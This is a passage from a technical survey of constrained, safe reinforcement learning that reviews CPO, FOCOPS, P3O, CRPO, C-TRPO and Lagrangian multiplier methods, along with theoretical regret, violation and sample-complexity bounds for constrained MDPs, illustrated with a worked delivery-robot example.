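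In practice, multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers do. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how networks generalise. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby. And once the agent has learned to avoid a dangerous state, its new data no longer include that state, so the network can lose the high multiplier it learned there and the agent returns to it.

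Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It computes a target for each sampled state, $\max(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho F(s))$, where $F(s)$ is the expected future cost from that state, and fits the network to these targets by supervised learning. It also adds a quadratic penalty with weight $\rho$ to the policy's objective, making the objective an augmented Lagrangian.

The quadratic term would stop the delivery robot's switching. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\rho = 60$, the best policy takes the short route 80% of the time and exceeds the cost limit by 0.2. The update raises $\lambda$ to $60 \times 0.2 = 12$. In the next round, the best policy takes the short route 40% of the time, and it stays there because the objective is now curved in $p$ and has a single peak at $\lambda = 12$. Stooke and colleagues had noted that a quadratic penalty provides friction much like their proportional term,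 but also adds a term that can counteract that friction.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of its policies is optimal. The proof assumes exact function approximation, an exact solution of each policy problem, a return that is concave in the policy, and a future cost that is convex in it. The last two assumptions do not hold in general. Paternain and colleagues avoided this difficulty by working with occupancy measures, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that approach is hard to use with infinitely many constraints.

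The experiments used eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. All the Lagrangian baselines used soft actor-critic as their base algorithm, so the comparison isolates the treatment of the multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that ALaM achieved the best overall balance of return and cost, while both the single multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network produced strong oscillations. PID control partly reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. When they kept the quadratic penalty but replaced the supervised fit with the usual gradient update, training became less stable.

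They also relaxed the constraint from zero expected future cost to 0.1 to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. An unsafe step has a cost of 1, so this allows a 10% chance of an immediate violation. The constraint therefore limits expected cost in each state rather than banning unsafe states.

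## Methods that limit every policy update

A Lagrangian method raises the weight on cost only after the agent exceeds its limit, so it relies on some violations during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced in 2017, instead predicts the cost of each new policy before adopting it and rules out policies whose predicted cost is too high. Achiam and colleagues presented it as the first general-purpose policy search method for CMDPs that guarantees the constraints are nearly satisfied at every update, even for neural network policies.

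### How CPO predicts the cost of a new policy

There is an exact formula for the cost of a new policy $\pi$ in terms of the current policy $\pi_k$ and its cost advantages $A_c$:

$$J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over the states that the new policy visits, and the agent has no data on those until it tries the policy. CPO therefore uses the data it already has and averages over the states that the current policy visited. This average, called a surrogate, is accurate for small changes of policy.

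For larger policy changes, the surrogate can underestimate the cost. Suppose a delivery robot enters a corridor on 10% of its trips and drives too fast on 10% of those entries, which incurs a cost of 1. Its expected cost per trip is 0.01. If a new policy doubles both probabilities, the true expected cost rises to 0.04, but the surrogate (ignoring discounting) predicts 0.03. The surrogate includes the extra entries at the old rate of speeding and the extra speeding at the old rate of entry, but it omits the extra speeding on the extra entries.

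Achiam and colleagues proved that this error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\bar D}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A_c(s,a)]\big|,$$

where $\bar D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. An algorithm could add this error to the predicted cost and subtract the matching error from the predicted return. Starting from a feasible policy, it would then never break the limit and never lose return. As with TRPO's theorem, though, the correction might permit only tiny steps, so CPO replaces it with a trust region of size $\delta$:

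$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d,\\
& \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

### Computing the step

Even this problem is too hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of parameters, so the code solves a simpler one. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the reward objective, $b$ the gradient of the cost, $e = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess over the limit, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. Each round goes as follows.

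1. The agent collects a batch of data with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates $g$, $b$, $H$ and $e$ from it.
2. The algorithm finds the $\Delta$ that maximises $g^\top\Delta$ subject to $e + b^\top\Delta \le 0$ and $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta \le \delta$. The first condition is the linearised cost constraint, and the second is the trust region.
3. If no $\Delta$ meets both conditions, the algorithm takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows: $\Delta = -\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top H^{-1}b)}\;H^{-1}b$.
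4. A line search shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold on the collected data.

The recovery step is needed when even the largest permitted step would leave the linearised cost above the limit, that is, when $e > \sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}$.

Step 2 also produces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, because the solution moves in the direction $H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$. CPO recomputes $\lambda$ in every round, whereas a Lagrangian method carries it over from the previous one. The earlier two-route problem, where the best policy takes the short route on 40% of trips, shows the difference. With $\delta = 0.01$ and starting from 10%, CPO's successive policies take the short route on about 14%, 19%, 25%, 31%, 37% and 40% of trips, and then stay at 40%. The multiplier is 0 for the first five updates and rises to its optimal value of 12 at the sixth. The plain Lagrangian update was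 still switching between the two routes at this point. However, this problem is easy for CPO because the surrogate is exact when the robot makes only one decision and so cannot change which states it visits.

### A bound that every policy satisfies

For the update with the trust region, Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the violation:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

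With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted excess over the cost limit is about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the theorem's bound, including one that incurs the maximum cost at every step. The 2017 experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the permitted excess to about 5,600 and the largest possible discounted cost to 200. The cost limits in those experiments were between 0.1 and 10.

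The conclusion does not depend much on the illustrative value $\epsilon = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the excess to at most 10 would require either $\epsilon$ below about 0.007 in every state or a trust region roughly 20,000 times smaller. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* has a bound with the same factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ and acknowledges that the bound loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region also shrinks.

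The bound measures the excess over the limit $d$, not over the previous policy's cost, so errors do not accumulate across updates as long as each update has a solution. When an update has no solution, no theorem covers how many recovery steps the agent needs.

The bound also assumes an exact solution of the update, and the code departs from that in several ways:

- It estimates the advantages from sampled episodes with learned value networks. For the larger robots, Achiam and colleagues had to tune the estimator for cost separately, because one setting greatly overestimated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.
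- It replaces the objective and the cost constraint with straight lines and the divergence with a quadratic.
- It never inverts $H$, which has a row for every parameter of the network. The conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, approximates the products it needs.
- The line search checks the constraints on the same batch that produced the step, so it cannot detect a batch that happens to look safer than the policy is.

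To compensate for approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. This "cost shaping" penalises the agent for approaching unsafe states as well as for entering them. In their tests it almost completely made up for the errors, and CPO came close to satisfying the constraint even without it.

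### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, each with a single constraint. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running round a wide circle but has to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects green apples and has to avoid red bombs. A point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid were tested on Circle, but only the point mass and the ant were tested on Gather. The policy networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and the results are averages over five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other agents.

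The main baseline was primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region steps and shaped cost as CPO. CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit on all five tasks and followed the limit almost exactly on the two simplest. PDO usually ended with a feasible policy but over- or under-corrected during training. On Ant-Circle, its cost was acceptable until around the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than PDO could adjust, and the cost increased sharply. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce its return.

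"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compared CPO with fixed penalties on Ant-Circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant ignored the boundary, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Achiam and colleagues concluded from these results that CPO generally enforces constraints better than PDO without giving up return. The evidence is reasonable for these five tasks, and the failure on Ant-Circle convincingly illustrates the problem of a slow multiplier. But they tried only two learning rates for PDO's multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. A wider search was warranted because the learning rate affects how fast the multiplier responds, which is PDO's weakness. Their learning curves also mostly show the shaped cost, which both algorithms constrained, rather than the true cost.

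CPO is the best-known method with a guarantee at every update, but its first author later moved to a method without one because it worked better. Achiam (2021) explains the change in a doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The team built Safety Gym, which had harder and more varied tasks, and repeated the comparison there. This produced "surprising results that conflict with our earlier experiments", with Lagrangian methods meeting the limits more reliably than CPO. Achiam attributes this to CPO's approximation errors, which prevented it from satisfying the constraints on harder tasks. The next project therefore looked for a method with CPO's quick response and the Lagrangian methods' reliability across tasks, and led to the PID-controlled multiplier.

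### FOCOPS: solving the update before involving the network

Other researchers kept CPO's aim and tried to remove its approximations. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, first solve CPO's update as if the policy could be any table of probabilities. The problem is then convex, and its solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

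Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. With $\tau = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 becomes about half as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A second stage trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ using ordinary gradient steps. The method, called FOCOPS, needs no matrix $H$ and no linearised constraint.

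If the current policy is feasible, the theorem gives $\pi^*$ the same violation bound as CPO, with the same weakness at high discount factors. The theorem does not cover the network, which only approximates $\pi^*$. The implementation departs further from the theorem because computing the correct $\tau$ and $\lambda$ is impractical in large problems. Zhang, Vuong and Ross instead choose a fixed $\tau$ by trial and error and update $\lambda$ with the rule that Lagrangian methods use. Their $\lambda$ therefore accumulates from one update to the next, whereas CPO computes its multiplier afresh each time.

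"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" tests FOCOPS with ten seeds on six tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. FOCOPS earned the highest return on five. On the sixth, the Lagrangian version of TRPO earned slightly more but exceeded the cost limit by nearly 9%. CPO was the only one of the four methods whose average cost was below the limit on all six tasks, though FOCOPS exceeded it on two by margins within the statistical uncertainty. But CPO earned a lower return than FOCOPS on every task. These results support FOCOPS as a practical algorithm, but the version tested is closer to PPO-Lagrangian than to the algorithm in the theorem.

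### P3O: a penalty that switches on at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the multiplier altogether. Their method, P3O, maximises

$$L_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ L_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $L_r$ is PPO's clipped objective, $L_c$ is a clipped prediction of the new policy's excess cost, and $\kappa$ is a penalty weight. Below the limit the second term vanishes and the agent trains with ordinary PPO. If the starting policy is infeasible, the same objective pushes the cost down, so P3O needs no separate recovery step. Further constraints simply add further terms.

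This is the kind of kinked penalty that solved the two-route problem for any weight above 12. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove more generally that if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the biggest optimal multiplier, the penalised and constrained updates have the same solutions. However, $\kappa$ has to be strictly larger, because at exactly 12 every share of short trips from 40% upwards gives the robot the same score of 6.4. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian. That follows from strong duality, which need not hold when the policies are neural networks of fixed size.

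A second theorem gives a reason to keep $\kappa$ small. Like CPO, P3O has to use states from the current policy, and the worst-case error this causes grows in proportion to $\kappa$ times the number of constraints times $\sqrt{\delta}$. So $\kappa$ must exceed an unknown multiplier but should not be much larger. In the code, $\kappa$ either grows during each update or stays fixed, with the advantages rescaled to a standard size so that one value suits many tasks. P3O also replaces the trust region with clipping, which neither theorem covers.

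P3O appeals to robotics researchers because it is so similar to PPO. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a version with normalised costs to train a humanoid's walking policy. Each constraint has its own $\kappa$ to tune, which brings back some of the work that constraints were meant to save.

The P3O and FOCOPS papers both include experiments on Ant-Circle with a cost limit of 50. The table gives the average return and cost that each team measured.

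| Method | FOCOPS paper: return / cost | P3O paper: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 637 / 50.4 | 190 / 27.7 |
| CPO | 391 / 50.0 | 214 / 57.7 |
| FOCOPS | 966 / 49.9 | 232 / 34.5 |
| P3O | not tested | 254 / 46.2 |

Each team's own method came first. The task settings or training length presumably differed, since the returns are on very different scales, but this does not explain everything. PPO-Lagrangian clearly beat CPO in one paper and came last in the other, where its cost was far below the limit. CPO met the limit in one and exceeded it by 15% in the other. P3O's lead over FOCOPS is also so small that their confidence intervals overlap. Results like these show that a method can work, but they are weak evidence for a ranking.

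### CRPO: alternating between reward and cost

CPO's recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) builds a whole algorithm from this idea. At each round the agent estimates its costs. If every estimate is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the agent takes an ordinary step towards higher reward. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce the cost for one violated constraint. This method has no multiplier to tune, and it responds to violations immediately, without the lag of a Lagrangian method.

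CRPO's theorem differs in kind from CPO's. It covers the final result of training and leaves the violation at each update open. In the tabular setting, after $T$ updates with the natural policy gradient (the step that TRPO takes, but with a step size fixed in advance), both the shortfall in return and the violation are at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}},$$

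where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This is a guarantee of reaching the best feasible policy from any starting point, which CPO lacks. It is slow, though. For a three-by-three grid with four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expression is $6{,}000/\sqrt{T}$, so it takes 36 million updates to fall to 1, and each update needs its own long run of value estimation.

The theorem also concerns a policy that the algorithm draws at random from those at which it took a reward step. A designer would have to store these old policies to apply the result exactly, as with average-iterate results for Lagrangian methods.

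Xu, Liang and Lan extend the result to a neural network with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the first set of weights. The error then includes a term that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that term takes a network about 256 times wider. In this setting, the violation after $T$ updates shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/T^{1/4}$ in an earlier analysis of a Lagrangian method. Reducing the violation tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many updates instead of 10,000 times.

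The CRPO experiments used TRPO for each policy update and networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, which the theorem does not cover. The tasks were Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-part arm, each with two constraints. Over ten seeds, CRPO brought the costs under their limits faster than a Lagrangian baseline with a tuned learning rate, then kept them close to the limits while earning a higher return. Both are standard beginner tasks, much easier than making a simulated humanoid walk.

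### C-TRPO: trust regions that contain only safe policies

In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) give a more specific explanation than Achiam's for CPO's constraint violations. They argue that the cost constraint doesn't affect CPO's updates until the policy is close to the limit. By then the policy is moving directly toward the limit, and a noisy estimate is enough to push it over. CPO then recovers, approaches the limit again and overshoots again.

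Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. To the usual divergence it adds a barrier term that depends on the remaining margin $m = d - J_c(\pi_k)$ and on the predicted rise in cost, $u$. The version they tested uses

$$\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \beta\left[u - (m-u)\log\frac{m}{m-u}\right] \le \delta.$$

For small $u$, the bracket is about $u^2/2m$, so the same rise in cost makes the term larger when the margin is small. The term is infinite beyond the limit. The trust region therefore flattens as the policy nears the limit, and the agent tends to move along the boundary instead of towards it. In the two-route problem with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a robot that takes the short route on 33% of trips would raise that share by about 4 percentage points in the next update, compared with 6 or 7 under CPO. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the update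 approaches CPO's.

If the algorithm could compute the true distance, starting from a safe policy would guarantee that every later policy is safe. For an idealised version that updates the policy continuously instead of in steps, Milosevic and colleagues prove that the policy never leaves the safe set and converges to the best feasible policy. The barrier in this method changes only the path to that policy, whereas a barrier added to the reward, as in some older methods, would shift the optimum. The proof requires exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a parametrisation that can represent every policy, such as a table.

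The true distance depends on the new policy's cost, which the agent does not know, so the code uses the same surrogate prediction as CPO. For this version, Milosevic and colleagues have only a bound like CPO's, with a smaller effective trust region. Because the code relies on estimates, the policy can still exceed the cost limit. C-TRPO then takes cost-reducing steps until the cost falls to 80% of the limit before it resumes optimizing the reward. Without this margin, an agent that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the boundary.

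Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and ten million steps per run. Besides return and final cost, they measured cost regret, the sum of all violations over training, which is the right measure for a method meant to be safe at every update. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best, and unlike CPO it ended below the cost limit. Its regret was clearly lower than that of the other methods with high returns, but not zero. P3O had lower regret but also a lower return, because it stayed well below the limit. When the two parts of C-TRPO were tested separately, both the reshaped trust region and the 80% rule reduced violations, so the geometry in the theorem accounts for only part of the improvement.

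## Theorems about learning safely from scratch

The proof that C-TRPO never leaves the safe set assumes exact gradients, which an agent can compute only if it already knows how its environment responds. Other theorems cover an agent that knows the possible states and actions, the number of steps in an episode and the cost limit, but has to learn the transition probabilities by acting. Some of them also assume the agent knows the rewards and costs, because these are easier to learn. The theorems bound how much return the agent gives up while it learns and how far it exceeds the cost limit.

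### Two ways to add up violations

Suppose the agent trains for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Most of this theory drops discounting, so $J_r$ and $J_c$ are now expected totals over one episode. The reward regret compares the agent with the best feasible policy, whose return is $P^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(P^* - J_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

Theorists measure cumulative violation in two ways:

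$$V_{\text{signed}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{+}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

An episode below the limit can offset one above it in the signed sum, but not in the positive sum. Regret also has a positive version, because an unsafe policy can earn more than $P^*$ and so contribute a negative term.

Under the plain multiplier update, the delivery robot's signed violation cancels out while its positive violation keeps growing. In each five-round cycle, the robot spent two rounds 0.3 over the limit and three rounds 0.2 below it, so the signed violation over a cycle is $2 \times 0.3 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0$. The positive violation is 0.6 per cycle, or 0.12 per round. Signed regret also cancels, because the two rounds on the short route each earn 3.6 more than the best feasible return of 6.4 and the three on the long route each earn 2.4 less. After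 10,000 rounds, both signed totals are zero, but the positive violation has reached 1,200.

Signed violation is a sensible measure for constraints such as a monthly energy budget, where saving on one day makes up for excess on another. It is a poor measure of physical safety, because driving very cautiously today does not undo yesterday's crash.

The usual aim is a bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so that the average per episode shrinks to zero. If the bound is proportional to $\sqrt K$, halving the average takes four times as many episodes.

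### Optimistic learners

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proved bounds for four algorithms in the tabular setting. All four explore by optimism. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the results, and puts an error margin around every estimate. It then acts as if the most favourable values within those margins were true. The agent does well if they are, and otherwise collects data that correct them.

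An agent that is optimistic about costs treats an untested corridor as harmless until it has evidence of danger. The design therefore allows some early constraint violations, and the theorems bound their total.

Two of the algorithms solve a linear program over occupancy measures before every episode. With high probability the true CMDP lies within the error margins, so the optimistic problem has a feasible solution whenever the true problem does. Efroni and colleagues proved for both algorithms that positive regret and positive violation grow at most as $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors.

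The other two are Lagrangian methods. The paper bounds only their signed sums, because their policies keep switching between the two sides of the limit. Efroni and colleagues left open whether any Lagrangian method could have the stronger guarantee. The question mattered in practice because most of the methods people run with neural networks are Lagrangian.

### Lagrangian learners without cancellation

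*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave an initial answer with an augmented Lagrangian, but the algorithm required a lot of computation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) found an algorithm that needs less in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, by combining optimistic exploration with the regularisation that makes the last policy converge. Its positive regret and positive violation grow at most like $K^{0.93}$.

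The bound on the average violation shrinks very slowly, like $K^{-0.07}$, so halving it takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. But it rules out a learner that stays unsafe forever. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes that exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most of order $K^{0.93}/\varepsilon$, a vanishing share of the total. A signed bound, by contrast, allows a learner to break the limit in every second episode. Müller and colleagues also note that a designer can tighten the limit slightly to make most episodes safe rather than nearly safe.

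Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, brought the rate down to $\sqrt K$, the same as for the linear programs. Their multiplier takes only two values. It is 0 while the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and otherwise

$$\frac{H+1}{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is the Slater margin, the largest amount by which any policy stays below the limit. This reproduces the kinked penalty that solved the two-route problem, applied to an estimated cost. For episodes of ten steps and a margin of 0.1, the multiplier jumps between 0 and 110. The reward that the policy is trained on therefore changes abruptly, so Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an algorithm built for rewards that an adversary may change at will. The designer has to supply $\zeta$, which a learner starting from scratch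 would not normally know.

### Why zero violation needs prior knowledge

A slowly growing total still permits violations, and no algorithm can rule them out from the first episode onward without some knowledge of what is safe. Suppose the delivery robot faces two unmarked routes, one with zero cost and the other with an expected cost of 0.5, and does not know which is which. Its first policy takes the left route with some probability $q$. The expected cost is $0.5q$ if the left route is the dangerous one and $0.5(1-q)$ if the right one is. The larger of these is at least 0.25 for any $q$. Every first policy therefore breaks the limit of 0.2 in at least one of the two cases, even though a policy with zero cost exists in both.

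García and Fernández argued that an agent learning to fly a helicopter needs prior knowledge to stay safe, and Müller and colleagues make the same point about unknown CMDPs in general. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also treats prior knowledge as crucial for anticipating danger.

One piece of knowledge is enough. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent starts with a policy $\pi_0$ whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit. Their algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs:

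1. The agent follows $\pi_0$ until even a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below $(d + c_0)/2$, halfway between its true cost and the limit.
2. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit $d$.
3. Among these it picks the one with the highest optimistic return, follows it for an episode, and updates its estimates.

Suppose the robot knows that the long route is safe and that no trip can cost more than 1. It repeats the long route until its pessimistic estimate of that route's cost has fallen to 0.1. It has no data on the short route, so it must assume a cost of 1, but it can still take that route with probability $p$ as long as $p + 0.1(1-p) \le 0.2$, which allows about 11% of trips. Those trips supply data, and as the estimates approach the true costs, the permitted share of short trips rises towards the optimal 40%.

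Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent follows meets the limit, while regret grows only as $\sqrt K$. The limit applies only to expected cost, so the robot may well hit something on one of its first short trips.

The safe policy also needs some slack, $d - c_0$. Regret grows in proportion to $1/(d - c_0)$, and with no slack the robot could never try an unknown route. The initial phase, which uses only $\pi_0$, can also be long. For a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 0.1, the bound on its length is about $6 \times 10^{10}$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case upper bound, and most problems of that size are presumably much easier.

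### "Zero violation" in the signed sense

Some papers report small or zero violation without a known safe policy, but their guarantees are weaker than they sound. Liu, Zhou and colleagues have a second algorithm that needs only the value $c_0$, not the policy that attains it. Its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but this total is signed, so episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it. The algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, and the extra caution in later episodes offsets the early violations. If the delivery robot took the short route on its first 100 trips, its total violation would be 30, and 150 trips on the long route would bring the total back to zero. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes.

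Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, go further and prove "zero constraint violation" for an algorithm called Triple-Q, which learns action values directly and never estimates the transition probabilities. A running total of past shortfalls, which they call a virtual queue, serves as the multiplier. Their violation is again the signed sum, and the theorem applies only once

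$$K \ge \left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6}}{\zeta}\right)^5$$

with $S$ states and $A$ actions, even before a logarithmic factor that makes the requirement larger. For the problem with 25 states this is about $10^{31}$ episodes. The first algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues and Triple-Q both have a zero in the violation column of the usual comparison tables, but only the former keeps each policy within the limit.

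### How much data a safe final policy requires

For an agent that trains in a simulator, the main question is how much data it needs to find a good policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) answered this in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* for discounted problems with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. They assumed a generative model, a simulator that can be set to any state and action and returns a random next state. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the CMDP from these samples, and solves the estimated CMDP with a Lagrangian method.

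They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best return by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may fall short by $\varepsilon$ but must not exceed the limit at all. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

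For 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, these come to

$$\frac{100}{10^{-3}\times 10^{-2}} = 10^7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{100}{10^{-5}\times 10^{-2}\times 10^{-2}} = 10^{11}.$$

A simulator that delivers a million samples per second would need ten seconds for the relaxed goal and more than a day for the strict one. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 makes the strict goal require a million times as many samples as the relaxed one, instead of 10,000 times as many.

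The gap arises because the algorithm has to aim for a slightly tighter limit to be sure of meeting the true one, with a buffer at least as large as its estimation error. Each unit of tightening lowers the return by up to $\lambda^*$, the optimal multiplier, which can be as large as $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, here 100. Keeping the loss below 0.1 therefore requires a buffer of about 0.001. Estimating costs to within 0.001 instead of 0.1 takes $100^2$ times as many samples, which is exactly the ratio between the two results.

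Vaswani and colleagues also prove that the strict bound is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. For discount factors close enough to 1 and small enough $\varepsilon$, they construct problems on which every algorithm with the strict guarantee needs that many samples in the worst case. The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for ordinary MDPs. A constraint therefore requires almost no extra data if the designer tolerates a small violation, but much more if the designer tolerates none, especially when the feasible policies have little slack.

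Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that the agent can do without the simulator. It learns from ordinary episodes, each of which begins in the same state, and needs

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes for the relaxed and strict goals. With ten steps per episode, the example again gives $10^7$ and $10^{11}$, this time counted in episodes. A robot that takes ten steps per second would need about four months for the relaxed goal and more than 3,000 years for the strict one. The strict guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. For the episodes along the way, Liu, Li and Yang bound the signed violation, so a robot learning in the real world could break the limit many times before it receives its safe policy.

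### Uniform-PAC guarantees

Regret bounds and sample-complexity bounds both allow an agent to keep making mistakes forever. An agent whose regret grows slowly can keep making large mistakes, provided they become rare. A sample-complexity bound is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for an accuracy $\varepsilon$ that the designer fixes in advance, and an agent can satisfy it while making errors just below $\varepsilon$ indefinitely.

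Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) close both loopholes in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. For each $\varepsilon$, they count the episodes in an endless training run in which the policy falls short of the best return by more than $\varepsilon$, and the episodes in which it exceeds a limit by more than $\varepsilon$. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with high probability, both counts are at most a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the problem, for all $\varepsilon$ at once. The policies then converge to an optimal one, because for any $\varepsilon$, mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$ must eventually stop.

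Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues use a Lagrangian method with regularisation. Their algorithm gradually reduces both the strength of the regularisation and the learning rate, so the agent can train indefinitely, whereas Müller and colleagues fix the strength of the regularisation according to the planned number of episodes. According to Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, theirs was the first uniform-PAC algorithm for learning in an unknown CMDP.

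The number of mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{S^{7/2}A^2H^{25}}{\zeta^7\varepsilon^7}.$$

For the problem with 25 states, this is about $10^{45}$. It is polynomial, as the definition requires, but too large to guarantee anything about a training run that could take place. The result also implies that positive regret and violation grow at most like $K^{6/7}$, so halving the bound on their average per episode takes 128 times as many episodes. The same halving takes 20,000 times as many for Müller and colleagues and 4 times as many for Stradi and colleagues, whose regret bound does not by itself imply convergence.

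### Linear CMDPs

All these bounds grow with the number of states and so are useless for a robot with a camera. The simplest way past this is the linear CMDP. The designer supplies a feature map $\phi$, which describes each state-action pair by $d_\phi$ numbers, and the theory assumes that the reward, the cost and every transition probability are linear in those numbers:

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r, \qquad c(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_c, \qquad P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

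What the agent observes in one state then tells it something about all states with similar features.

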